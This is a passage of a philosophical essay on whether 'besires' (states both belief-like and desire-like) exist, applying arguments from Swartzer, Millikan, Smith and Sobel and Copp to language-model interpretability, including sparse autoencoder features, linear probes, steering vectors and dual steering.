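Humeans distrust besires partly because philosophers seem to have invented them to solve a problem about moral judgment. Swartzer (2013), in *Appetitive besires and the fuss about fit*, starts instead from appetites such as hunger and thirst. He examines the hypothesis that these desires are a kind of perceptual experience. On this view, thirst presents your body as needing water, much as your sense of where your limbs are presents your arm as bent. Thirst can therefore be inaccurate. If a medicine dries Ruth's mouth and makes her thirsty when her body has plenty of water, her thirst is a kind of illusion. But thirst also gets people to drink, as a desire does. If the hypothesis is right, thirst is a besire, even though Hume used it as an example of a state that doesn't represent anything.

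Swartzer uses the hypothesis to answer the charges that besires are incoherent, extravagant and ad hoc. If it commits us to besires and has none of these faults, then besires need not have them either. Thirst is not incoherent, because its two sides have different contents. It is perception-like about the body's need for water and desire-like about drinking. The hypothesis also does not seem extravagant, since everyone already accepts that there are appetites and perceptual experiences, and it only identifies appetites with a kind of perceptual experience. It is not ad hoc, because the case for it comes from the nature of appetites and does not depend on any view about moral motivation.

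However, a perceptual experience can persist even when the person knows it is misleading. A driver on a hot road may know that there is no puddle ahead and still seem to see one. Ruth's thirst may also continue after her doctor explains that the medicine is causing it. Thirst therefore fails Smith's test, which says that a belief-like state should tend to disappear given such information. Swartzer's hypothesis is easier to state in terms of standards. By those standards, Ruth's thirst is defective because it misrepresents what her body needs.

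The chapter on desires and reasons accepts that some states have both directions of fit, but it also distinguishes the feeling of hunger, mostly located in the abdomen, from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast might have the feeling without the desire, and a polite guest might have the desire without the feeling. Hunger, the example Swartzer relies on, therefore seems to have two parts that can each occur without the other.

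A defender of Swartzer could answer that the person fasting does want to eat but has a stronger reason not to, and that the guest's desire is not an appetite. It is still unclear whether someone could feel hungry without being drawn to food in any way. The chapter suggests that one kind of anorexia might be an example. If it is, hunger is a perception and a desire that usually occur together, and the Humean can say the same about thirst. A vector that encodes a language model's task preferences would be a closer analogue of an appetite than one that registers a formatting request.

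### Representations that describe and direct at once

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) gives a more detailed account of how one representation could have both roles. The name comes from the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Anscombe suggested that a grocery list can serve as either a shopping list or an inventory, and a pushmi-pullyu representation is like a list that is both at once.

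One of Millikan's examples is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The chicks run to her and eat. Millikan assumes that this is the only effect on chicks for which natural selection has preserved the call, so its function is to bring them to the food. This makes the call a directive, roughly "Come here now and eat!" But running to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food there, so the call is also a description, roughly "Here's food now." The two contents differ, as they do in the sophisticated version of the besire theory.

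The chick's internal process matters most for the factoring reply. Millikan supposes that the hen's call leads directly to running, without the chick forming a belief that there is food by the hen, retrieving a desire to eat, and inferring from the two that it should run. Where the chick runs depends directly on where the hen has found food.

For this reason, Millikan denies that the call is a conjunction of a description and a directive. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure directive only by combining it with facts. This takes practical inference, a more sophisticated ability than any the chick needs to respond to the call.

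We can also put her point in terms of users, meaning whatever in the chick responds to a representation. If the call had two separate parts, the chick would need a user that could handle the description without the directive. You can drop the second half of a real conjunction, such as "There is food by the hen, and you are to go there", and reason from the first. A chick that could do this might, after eating, use the first half to remember where to look tomorrow. If the chick can only run towards the call, it can't use one half without the other.

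Millikan's remarks on honeybees fit this reading. There is evidence that a returning bee's dance first leads other bees to mark the nectar's location on an inner map. Millikan counts this mark as another pushmi-pullyu representation if the only thing a bee ever does with it is fly to the place, even though it might look like a pure description.

She also expects that beliefs and desires evolved later than these representations, because organisms often develop specialised structures from multipurpose ones. If so, the fact that Ruth can believe there is food in the kitchen without wanting any does not show that the chick's response contains a hidden belief. This gives the argument about the amphibious car a biological basis.

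A human intention can serve two purposes. Ruth's intention to drive to the airport directs what she does, and she also uses it to predict that she will be out at seven, so she doesn't arrange a phone call for then. Millikan thinks that the brain may well use one representation for both purposes, since it would be wasteful to store it twice. That representation would have two users. Separate users therefore show that a state has separate parts only if they rely on different parts.

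Artiga raises a more general problem in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, arguing that Millikan's theory makes every representation pushmi-pullyu. In the theory, a representation describes the condition that explains why the response to it succeeds, and it directs the effect it has the function of producing. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, the slap describes approaching danger and directs other beavers to hide. Artiga argues that every representation in the theory has a user, and that the user's response is both the response whose success the condition explains and the effect the representation has the function of producing.

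If Artiga is right, Ruth's belief that there is petrol in the car would also count as a pushmi-pullyu representation, so calling a state pushmi-pullyu would be no evidence that it is a besire. But the argument about users depends on whether the animal can do anything with the description besides follow the directive, not on how the theory assigns contents.

### A test for networks and an anti-Humean prediction

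The test and the prediction that follow are extrapolations from McDowell's and Millikan's arguments. Neither philosopher proposed them or was writing about language models.

Suppose, as before, that a vector registers a prompt's request for capital letters and also makes the model write in capitals. The vector's users are the later computations in the network that respond to it. The test is whether the vector has a tracking part and a motivating part with separate users. If the later computations can use the vector only to produce capitals, and not to answer "Did the user ask for capitals?", then the model is like the chick, and the vector can't be divided into these two parts. If the model can both answer the question and comply, the Humean still has to show that the two abilities use different parts of the vector, because it might instead be a single representation with two uses, like Millikan's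 intentions.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each user responds to a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights r for the user that answers the question and c for the user that produces capitals. Adding a change d to the activation changes the first sum by r·d and the second by c·d. If r = (1, 2) and c = (2, 4), then c·d is always twice r·d, so no change can affect one user without affecting the other. But if c = (2, 1), the change d = (1, −2) lowers the first sum by 3 and leaves the second unchanged.

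Real users are more complicated than this, and in a space with thousands of dimensions two sets of weights will almost never be exactly proportional. It would be safer for a besire theorist to claim only that the two sums rise and fall together across all the changes that ordinary prompts produce. But the Humean may not accept this as enough, because separability only requires that one sum could change without the other, and an artificial change might show that this is possible.

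On the anti-Humean view, any change to the tracking should also change the motivation. If an experimenter weakens the vector's tracking role, so that the model is worse at reporting the request and at using it for other purposes, the model should also become less inclined to write in capitals. The experimenter should check this at the beginning of the answer, because once the model has written a line in capitals, that text alone may lead it to continue. If the model lost track of the request but still began its answers in capitals, that would be strong evidence against the besire, provided that nothing else in the prompt or its training explained the capitals.

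The opposite result, in which the model stops writing in capitals but still tracks the request, is harder to interpret. Millikan cites a suggestion by Marc Jeannerod that people imagine a movement without making it by inhibiting the usual connections to the motor pathways. If so, the brain can represent the movement in the same way whether or not the person moves. Likewise, if you disconnect a thermostat's wire, its strip still bends but the heating stays off. Disabling the later computations that turn the vector into capitals is similar, and an anti-Humean can reasonably deny that it divides the vector in two.

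That defence is not available if the experimenter changes only the vector and leaves the later computations as they were. If the model then writes in lower case but reports the request as accurately as before, an anti-Humean could still follow McDowell and say that the model's grasp of the request is clouded. To support this, they would need to show that the model had become worse at some task other than writing in capitals that also depends on the request.

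## The sceptical view: vector decomposition cannot decide the question

### One vector, many sums

The Humean and the anti-Humean disagree about whether a vector has a tracking part and a motivating part, but both assume that there is a fact about what its parts are, which a sceptic can question. The vector (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), and also of (1, 5) and (2, −1). Any vector can be one of the parts. If one part is (100, −7), the other is (−97, 11). A Humean who calls (3, 0) the belief and (0, 4) the desire needs a reason beyond the arithmetic to prefer that pair. A vector can be written as a sum without being made of two separate things, just as someone can walk five kilometres in a straight line and finish three kilometres east and four kilometres north of where they started without making two journeys.

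Requiring the parts of a vector to be at right angles does not make the decomposition unique. The vector (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), but also of (3.5, 3.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and both pairs are at right angles. Whether two vectors are at right angles also depends on the choice of units, which should not affect whether a model has one mental state or two. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If an engineer doubled the first entry of every activation in a simple network and halved every later weight that multiplies it, the network would give the same outputs, but the two vectors would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not at right angles.

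A Humean can reply that some ways of dividing a thing are better than others. You can divide a glass of salt water into a top half and a bottom half, or into salt and water, and a chemist has good reason to prefer the second division. Similarly, one split of a vector would be better than the rest if its parts passed the Humean's test of separability. But the evidence that they passed would come from an experiment, and the decomposition would only have helped the experimenters choose which changes to try.

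### Splits from a sparse autoencoder

A split might also be better because its parts occur in other activations. Suppose a researcher records thousands of activations, and nearly all are multiples of (1, 5) or (2, −1), or occasionally a sum of the two. Then (1, 5) + (2, −1) is a better description of (3, 4) than (3, 0) + (0, 4), because (1, 5) and (2, −1) also occur alone.

Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list a, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

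a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that the rebuilt activation x̂ is close to x even though nearly all the entries of a are zero. The function σ removes negative entries and, in many versions, weak ones. Each entry of a multiplies one column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder approximates x as a sum of a few of these directions, out of thousands, plus a constant. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each one stands for a single concept, unlike single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts.

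If these features are the network's natural parts, the Humean will ask whether any single feature both registers something and produces it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied a version of this question in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They gave an input score and an output score to each of 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 features in all.

Both scores use a list of the twenty tokens that the feature's direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's last layer. For the input score, the researchers find the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and calculate the share that are on the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the highest-ranked token from the list becomes, adjusting for its rank.

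For example, a feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it by the right amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

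Arad and colleagues found that few features score high on both measures. They give no percentage, but in their plot of one score against the other, most features lie close to one of the axes. In the first half of the network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern is reversed.

The output score does help to predict which features are useful for steering. On a standard test of steering in the larger model, where the best possible mark is 2, dropping features with low output scores raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. (The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues announce is relative to lower marks that another team had published.)

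The study could have missed the features that most resemble besires, because its input score only counts cases where the words that activate a feature are the same as the words it favours. A feature that responded to "Please answer in capitals" and favoured words such as "THE" would get a low input score, even though it registered the request. The hair feature must also respond to something in the text, or it would never be active. This weakens the Humean's case for taking these findings as a sign that networks keep registering and producing separate.

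The middle layers are a further problem, because features there tend to score low on both measures. In a different model, Isha Agarwal and colleagues found that probing and steering both worked best in the middle. The features for "primary" and for hair concern different things, so they are not a belief and a desire that make up one apparent besire. To factor a formatting vector, the Humean would need two features that add up to it, one that registers the request and one that produces compliance.

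The sceptic can also object that the features depend on choices researchers make when training the autoencoder, such as the length of the list a and how strongly training discourages non-zero entries. Suppose (3, 4) is common among the recorded activations. An autoencoder with room for only two features might represent it as (1, 5) + (2, −1). One with room for a third could have a feature for (3, 4) itself, because one non-zero entry is sparser than two. The same activation would then be a compound in the first autoencoder and simple in the second.

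In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small autoencoder has several more specific features in a larger one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) discusses this and reports that features close to a probe's direction tend to be about equally good for steering. If several neighbouring features steer a model about equally well, it is unclear which of them the Humean should call the desire.

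The Humean could answer by finding the same split in autoencoders of many sizes and designs. Arad and colleagues used only one family of ready-made autoencoders, with about 16,000 features per layer, and say others need testing. Even a stable split would not establish whether either part was a belief or a desire.

### Beliefs also change behaviour

The few features that score high on both measures look like the best candidates for besires. One of them, in layer 18 of the smaller model, responds to the word "contact", with an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. But when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote "lenses" instead of repeating "contact".

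The model continued as if the word "contact" had just appeared in the text, much as it wrote "school" when the researchers amplified the feature for "primary". Other features with high input scores also tended to produce words that often occur near the words on their lists. A simple explanation is that amplifying such a feature makes the model process the text as if it contained a word that isn't there, and then continue as usual. This resembles the effect of a false belief, and we don't have to suppose that the model wants anything to explain it.

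People's beliefs affect their behaviour in the same way. If you believe it is raining, you take an umbrella, and if someone persuades you that the rain has stopped, you leave it at home. They have steered you by changing your belief about the rain, but that belief hasn't become a desire, because you wanted to stay dry all along.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a representation in a language model belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

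- **Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about claims that the model should know. This is not enough by itself. One set of probes was right more than 80 percent of the time about common facts, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time once the researchers added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly".
- **Coherence** means that the model's apparent beliefs fit together. If it believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a claim should make no difference. A representation of what most Westerners believe might also pass this test.
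- **Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation works for different subjects. A method that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail.
- **Use** means that the model draws on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

They illustrate use with an imaginary experiment. In the prompt, you say that it is raining, you don't want to get wet, and you could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper. In another example, you want to save money on a record player, and one shop charges $50 and another $75. After a similar push on "75 is bigger than 50", the model recommends the $75 record player "because it is cheaper".

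In both examples, the intervention changes the model's advice but not the goal of staying dry or saving money. Herrmann and Levinstein count such a result as evidence that the representation is a belief. So a direction that both tracks a feature and steers the output may simply have met two of the criteria for belief, accuracy and use. The Humean would then have no besire to factor into a belief and a desire.

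In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria to real models. They trained linear probes on activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which the researchers count as use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for single attention heads were particularly encouraging.

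This is good evidence that one direction can be both readable and steerable without being a besire. It is weaker evidence that the directions are beliefs, because a push can change behaviour in ways that a change in belief would not. The umbrella example supports the belief reading because the model switches to the newspaper, which still serves the goal of keeping you dry. If it had started writing about apples, the push would have changed its behaviour without showing that the representation was a belief about umbrellas.

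A besire theorist might say that a formatting vector is different, because adding it produces compliance even when the prompt states no goal. But developers train chat models to do what users ask, so the model may have a standing tendency to comply that plays the same role as your wish to stay dry. If the vector makes the model register a request, that tendency could then produce the compliance.

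### What a desire would need

If steering is not enough for desire, the sceptic should say what is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes a definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which a desire for something is a disposition to do whatever would usually achieve it if your beliefs were true. One mark of a desire is therefore that an agent pursues what it wants by different means, depending on what it believes will work. If Ruth wants her brother to reach the airport and the car won't start, she calls a taxi. If there are no taxis, she wakes a neighbour.

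A steering vector for capitals could produce capital letters by making capitalised tokens more probable, without giving the model a desire for capitals. To test for a desire, an experimenter could give the model a text editor and block it from typing capitals directly. If the model then used the editor's "convert to upper case" command, or wrote a short program to do the same, it would be pursuing capitals by other means. If it just typed in lower case, the vector's effect would look more like a habit.

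Another mark of desire, already included in Smith's account, is that it persists when the agent learns that its object is absent. This is harder to test with steering, because the experimenter adds the vector at every token, so the vector persists whatever the model learns. The test has to use an activation that the model produces itself, and check whether it remains when the model learns that its answer is not yet in capitals.

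*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* leaves open whether language models have desires by these standards. It cites an objection by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as using many means to one end. Coding agents, however, break a task into steps, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But the user sets their goals, and their behaviour may come from a patchwork of training, system prompts and instructions rather than a coherent set of desires. The article also suggests that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

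Stalnaker defines belief in terms of desire. To believe that P is to be disposed to do what would satisfy your desires if P and the rest of your beliefs were true. On this account, (3, 0) could not be a belief by itself.

The Humean can accept this. Stalnaker's definitions may imply that anything with beliefs also has some desires, but they don't tie any particular belief to any particular desire. Ruth could still believe that the promise binds her without wanting to keep it, as long as she wants other things. An experimenter could also split a vector and then test each part for the marks of belief and desire. The decomposition would help the experimenter choose what to test, but the experimenter would determine what each part was from the model's behaviour.

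### Can direction of fit sort states at all?

All of this assumes that philosophers can say what makes a state a belief or a desire. Direction of fit is supposed to do that, but Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that it fails. Their main target is Smith's definition, on which a perception that p is false tends to remove a belief that p but not a desire that p.

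Smith has to mention a perception, because facts that a person hasn't noticed don't change their beliefs. Sobel and Copp ask what kind of state this perception is. Suppose it is, or includes, a belief that p is false. Then, by Smith's definition, a belief is a state that tends to disappear when we acquire a contrary belief. This is true, but it explains belief in terms of belief, and Smith was trying to say what beliefs are.

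If it is instead only an appearance that p is false, the definition gives the wrong results. Fred is sure that it won't rain. When he sees huge black clouds approaching, he agrees that it looks like rain but remains just as sure. By Smith's test, his state looks like a desire for dry weather, when it is a stubborn belief. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops caring whether they win once they start to lose. Her desire disappears when it appears not to be satisfied, so by the same test it looks like a belief.

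Requiring the person to take the appearance as evidence against p would be a compromise, but it makes the definition circular again, because to take something as evidence is to believe that it counts in favour of a conclusion. Allowing any state with the content that p is false does not help either. If Ruth became happy never to have seen Paris, her happiness would tend to remove her desire to see it, and the test would then classify that desire as a belief.

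Law considers a defence of Smith that appeals to blocked tendencies. Sugar tends to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with it, and perhaps a stubborn belief likewise has a blocked tendency to disappear. Law replies with the Müller-Lyer illusion. A teacher draws two equal lines, measures them, and adds arrowheads that make them look unequal. The teacher believes as firmly as before that they are equal, and Law sees no reason to think that this belief has a blocked tendency to disappear. Smith could say that the measurement blocks the tendency, but it does so only because the teacher believes the result, so the definition would have to mention beliefs to say when the tendency shows itself.

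The same difficulty affects tests on a network. Suppose a prompt contains a request for capitals, and a later line says that the request was meant for a different assistant. If the activation that tracks the request remains, it might be a desire, or it might be a belief that remains because the model doesn't believe the later line. To tell which, the experimenter needs to know whether the model believes that line, which requires already having a way to recognise its beliefs.

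Some philosophers respond by defining direction of fit in terms of what ought to happen, but this may not help the Humean. Law imagines that someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you succeed. The evidence then gives you a reason to drop the belief, and the money gives you a reason to keep it. These reasons don't contradict each other because they are of different kinds. Law concludes that even a state with a single content could have both directions of fit, which Smith had called incoherent. But the example does not quite provide a besire, because you have a reason to keep believing in the pixies but may not want them to be there.

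Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, offers a version of direction of fit meant to avoid two of Sobel and Copp's objections. On this version, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes a more exact form of the claim about desires, on which a desire that P gives you a subjective reason to make P the case if it is not. This could classify Fred and Sue correctly, since Fred ought to change his mind when he sees the clouds, whether or not he does. But to apply it to a vector, an experimenter would have to find out whether an activation gives a model a reason to do anything, which no measurement of activations shows directly.

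The Humean has a better reply. Sobel and Copp concede that a plausible account of belief and desire could draw on a variety of roles these states play, including roles in inference, and not on direction of fit alone. The Humean can adopt such an account and keep the argument from listlessness, because we don't need an exact definition of direction of fit to recognise what Ruth believes and desires. We can tell that she still believes in her promise because she says so when we ask, infers that her brother will be angry, and would change her mind if he released her. We can tell that she has lost the desire because she makes no attempt to get him to the airport by any means.

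Smith also used direction of fit to argue that anyone with a goal must have a desire, so a Humean who makes this reply and gives up Smith's definition needs another argument for that claim. If belief and desire each involve many roles, there may also be borderline states that have some of the roles of each but too few to count as either. A formatting vector might help a model to report a request and comply with it, but play no part in its other inferences and never lead it to try another method when the usual one fails. The Humean could then split the vector in two without finding a belief or a desire.

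## Does a gap between the best probe and the best steering vector show two states?

### One feature or two

The direction that best detects a request for capital letters may differ from the direction that best makes the model write in capitals. Whether this difference supports the Humean depends on how the experimenter found the two directions.

The experimenter may have sorted the data in two ways, by whether the prompt asks for capitals and by whether the model goes on to write in capitals. These are different features, and they disagree whenever the model ignores a request. It would be no surprise to find a direction for each, and the two directions would be reasonable candidates for two states. (Researchers have collected similar cases with harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse.)

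Alternatively, the experimenter may have sorted the prompts only once, by whether they ask for capitals, and then looked for the direction that best detects this feature and the one that best steers the model. These are two directions for a single feature, and they can differ even when only one variable in the network encodes the request.

### A scoring rule and a displacement

A probe is a rule for scoring activations, while a steering vector is a displacement that moves an activation. They are different kinds of thing, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. A price list and a shopping basket differ in the same way. If apples cost £2 and pears cost £3, and you buy two apples and three pears, the price list and the basket are both (2, 3), and you pay £13. If the shop sold apples in pairs, the price list would be (4, 3) and your basket would be (1, 3). You would still pay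 £13, but the two lists would no longer match.

The sceptic's example works the same way. An engineer doubles the first entry of every activation and adjusts the later weights so that the network's outputs don't change. A steering vector of (1, 1) then has to become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The steering vector and the probe's weights were identical before the change and are now about 37 degrees apart. We therefore can't infer how many states there are from the angle between a probe and a steering vector.

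A Humean can reply that the best probe and the best steering vector also differ in performance, because the best probe often steers the model poorly. To see why that might happen, we need to know what makes a probe or a steering vector the best.

### The best probe

Suppose an experimenter has recorded activations from prompts that ask for capitals and from prompts that don't. The difference between the two groups' mean activations is Δμ. A good probe w gives the two groups very different average scores, and gives similar scores to prompts in the same group. The difference between the average scores is w·Δμ, and the variance of the scores within a group is wᵀΣw. Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activation vector varies among prompts in the same group and how far each pair of entries varies together.

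Doubling the weights doubles the difference between the groups and the spread within them, so it makes the probe no better. We can therefore fix w·Δμ at 1 and look for the weights that make the variance as small as possible. By Lagrange's method, the best weights satisfy

Σw = cΔμ

for some constant c. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives

w = cΣ⁻¹Δμ.

The best probe, called Fisher's linear discriminant, is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This correction uses some entries of the activation to cancel irrelevant variation in others, so the probe can point in a very different direction from the mean difference.

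For example, take a network whose activations have only two entries and follow the formula

activation = z(1, 0) + s(8, 1) + tiny noise.

Let z be +1 if the prompt asks for capitals and −1 if it doesn't. Let s be how formal the prompt is, a random variable independent of z with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from the noise, the first entry is z + 8s and the second is s.

The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along (1, 0). But the first entry poorly predicts whether a prompt contains the request, because formality affects it much more than z does. If s follows a bell curve, a random prompt with the request has a higher first entry than a random prompt without it only about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

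The within-class covariance has rows (64, 8) and (8, 1), plus a little noise that makes the matrix invertible. Applying its inverse to the mean difference gives a probe along (1, −8). This probe subtracts eight times the second entry from the first, which removes formality and leaves z. A prompt with the request and a formality of 0.5 has activation (5, 0.5) and scores 5 − 4 = 1. A prompt without the request and a formality of 1 has activation (7, 1) and scores 7 − 8 = −1.

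The best probe is about 83 degrees from the mean difference because formality also affects the activation. Only one variable in this network, z, carries the request, and a prompt's formality is not a desire for capitals. A Humean who counted states by directions might mistakenly find a belief along (1, −8) and a desire along (1, 0).

Brain researchers face the same problem when they fit weights to signals from many sensors. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues illustrate it with a surgeon who must decide where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon needs to know where a function originates, and the weights that best decode it may be misleading. A decoder can give weight to a source with no relevant signal only because that source helps to cancel noise, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions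 in the Human Brain* explains.

A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern is the way the signal appears in them. We turn a filter into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the activations, pooled across both groups. In the example, this matrix has the rows (65, 8) and (8, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −8) gives (1, 0). The best probe and the mean difference are therefore the filter and the pattern of the same signal.

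### Two variables with no gap

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose a second network has separate variables for tracking and motivation:

activation = r(1, 0) + m(0, 1) + tiny noise.

Here r is +1 if the network registers a request for capitals, m is +1 if the network is set to write in capitals, and each is −1 otherwise. If the model does as asked on every prompt in the data, r and m always agree. The activations are then close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the mean difference points along (1, 1). If the noise is equal in both entries, the covariance correction doesn't change this direction, so the best probe also points along (1, 1).

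The same direction also steers the network. Adding (2, 2) to (−1, −1) gives (1, 1), which makes the network register a request and write in capitals. There is no gap between the probe and the steering vector, so a besire theorist might take the vector to be a single state with two roles, even though the network has two variables.

More data of the same kind would not correct this mistake, because r and m would still agree. The experimenter needs cases where they disagree, such as a prompt containing a request for capitals when the model has instructions to ignore formatting requests. The activation for that prompt would be (1, −1), which scores zero on the (1, 1) probe. A probe along (1, 0) would still read r correctly, and one along (0, 1) would read m. The experimenter could also make r and m disagree by adding (2, 0) to (−1, −1), which changes only r.

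Real mean differences may combine several variables. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the difference between two activations is usually a sum of contributions from several overlapping concepts. Some overlap is unavoidable if a model has more concepts than its activations have entries, because at most d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another.

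On their account, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference vector, and the mixture affects how well steering works on a particular prompt. This would explain why a steering vector often works on one prompt and fails on another. They tested this on 100 concepts in several models and report that the results fit. If they are right, finding one direction that works as both a probe and a steering vector is weak evidence for a single state. But the overlapping concepts might all be descriptive, so their account does not show that the mixture includes a belief and a desire.

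### The best steering direction

The best steering vector is the small push that changes the model's behaviour most for a given side effect. The derivation below is an inference from the definitions and does not come from a published source.

Suppose we measure the behaviour as the logarithm of the odds that the model's next word is in capitals. Adding a small vector d to the activation changes this measure by about g·d, where g is the behaviour gradient, which lists how quickly the measure changes with each entry of the activation.

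A common measure of the side effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's predictions on unrelated text with and without the push. It is zero if the predictions are the same and positive if they differ. Since it is at its lowest when there is no push, it has no slope there, and for small pushes it grows with the square of their size:

K ≈ ½dᵀGd.

G is the output-sensitivity matrix, which records how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in each entry and each pair of entries. To find the best push, we make g·d as large as possible while holding K fixed. Lagrange's method now gives g = cGd, so

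d = (1/c)G⁻¹g.

The best steering direction is G⁻¹ times the behaviour gradient, where G is the output-sensitivity matrix. The best probe, Σ⁻¹Δμ, has the same form, but Σ describes how activations vary from one text to another, while G describes how the rest of the network responds when activations change. The two formulas can therefore give different directions for a single variable.

In the formality example, suppose the later layers compute the request as the best probe does, by subtracting eight times the second entry from the first, and take formality from the second entry. The behaviour gradient is then (1, −8). Suppose also that the side effect is proportional to the squared change in the request score plus the squared change in formality. G then has rows (1, −8) and (−8, 65). Multiplying G by (1, 0) gives the behaviour gradient, so the best push is along (1, 0), which changes the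 request score without changing formality. The best push and the best probe are 83 degrees apart, although only z carries the request.

This angle is also a poor measure of how well the probe would steer. A push along (1, −8) raises the request score by 65 for every 8 it takes off formality. At the same side effect, it raises the request score 99 percent as much as a push along (1, 0). If the model's predictions were more sensitive to formality, so that the squared change in formality counted a hundred times as much, the best push would still be along (1, 0), but the probe would raise the request score only 63 percent as much. So in a network with one variable for the request, the best probe can steer well or badly, depending on how sensitive the network's outputs are to something else.

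### The type mismatch

Adding a probe's weights to an activation treats a scoring rule as a displacement. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a "type mismatch" in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, and argue that the addition is legitimate only in the special case where scoring rules and displacements coincide. (The first author is Kiho Park, not the philosopher who wrote against besires.)

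They propose a method called dual steering, which works at the last layer and uses the fixed vectors by which the model scores tokens. For any activation, we can take the average of these token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives the tokens. Dual steering adds the probe to this average instead of to the activation, and then finds an activation that would produce the new average. For a small step, the change in the activation, Δh, satisfies

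CΔh = εβ,

where β is the probe, ε is the size of the step and C is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. If C can be inverted, Δh = εC⁻¹β.

At the last layer, C is also the output-sensitivity matrix for the prompt. To first order, dual steering therefore corrects a probe in the same way that the formula G⁻¹g corrects a behaviour gradient. Park and colleagues also assume that the probe gives the exact log-odds of the concept, which makes β the gradient of those log-odds. The only remaining difference is that dual steering limits changes to the model's predictions for the prompt, while G measures changes on unrelated text.

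Suppose the prompt is "He is my" and the goal is to change the gender of the next word. Steering should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, dual steering changes the rest of the distribution as little as possible. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, they steered verbs towards the third person. Ordinary steering with the probe temporarily raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

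Ordinary steering often did better with the mean difference between activations. This fits the idea of a type mismatch, because the mean difference is already a displacement. Steering with it still tended to change the ranking of unrelated words, so the paper recommends dual steering in this case too.

These results concern only the last layer, whereas most steering is done in the middle layers. The assumption about the probe is also strict, since it has to hold even for activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

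### One concept in two forms

An anti-Humean can use the mismatch to explain the gap. You can describe north as a direction to walk in or as a rule that ranks places by latitude, and both describe the same thing. The steering vector and the probe might likewise express one concept, as a displacement and as a scoring rule.

Earlier work by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch supports a version of this idea. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines their lengths and the angle between them. The ordinary dot product is one, and aᵀMb, for a suitable matrix M, is another. According to Lee and colleagues, the three researchers showed that an appropriate inner product, which they call the causal inner product, unifies the claim that a probe can read a concept with the claim that a steering vector can change it. The formality example has a simple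 analogue, in which M is the output-sensitivity matrix and multiplying the steering direction (1, 0) by M gives the probe (1, −8).

However, such a conversion does not show that there is only one state. For any scoring rule w and displacement v with a positive dot product, some matrix M defines an inner product and satisfies Mv = w. In the network with separate variables for tracking and motivation, the rule (1, 0) reads only the tracking variable, while the displacement (1, 1) changes both. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) still turns (1, 1) into (1, 0).

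The anti-Humean therefore has to take M from independent facts about the network, not choose it to make the conversion work. Even that is not enough, because the covariance of the activations is an independent fact, and it converts the best probe into the mean difference whether one variable or several produced the data. The "one concept in two forms" reading explains how a gap could occur without two states, but it doesn't rule out two states.

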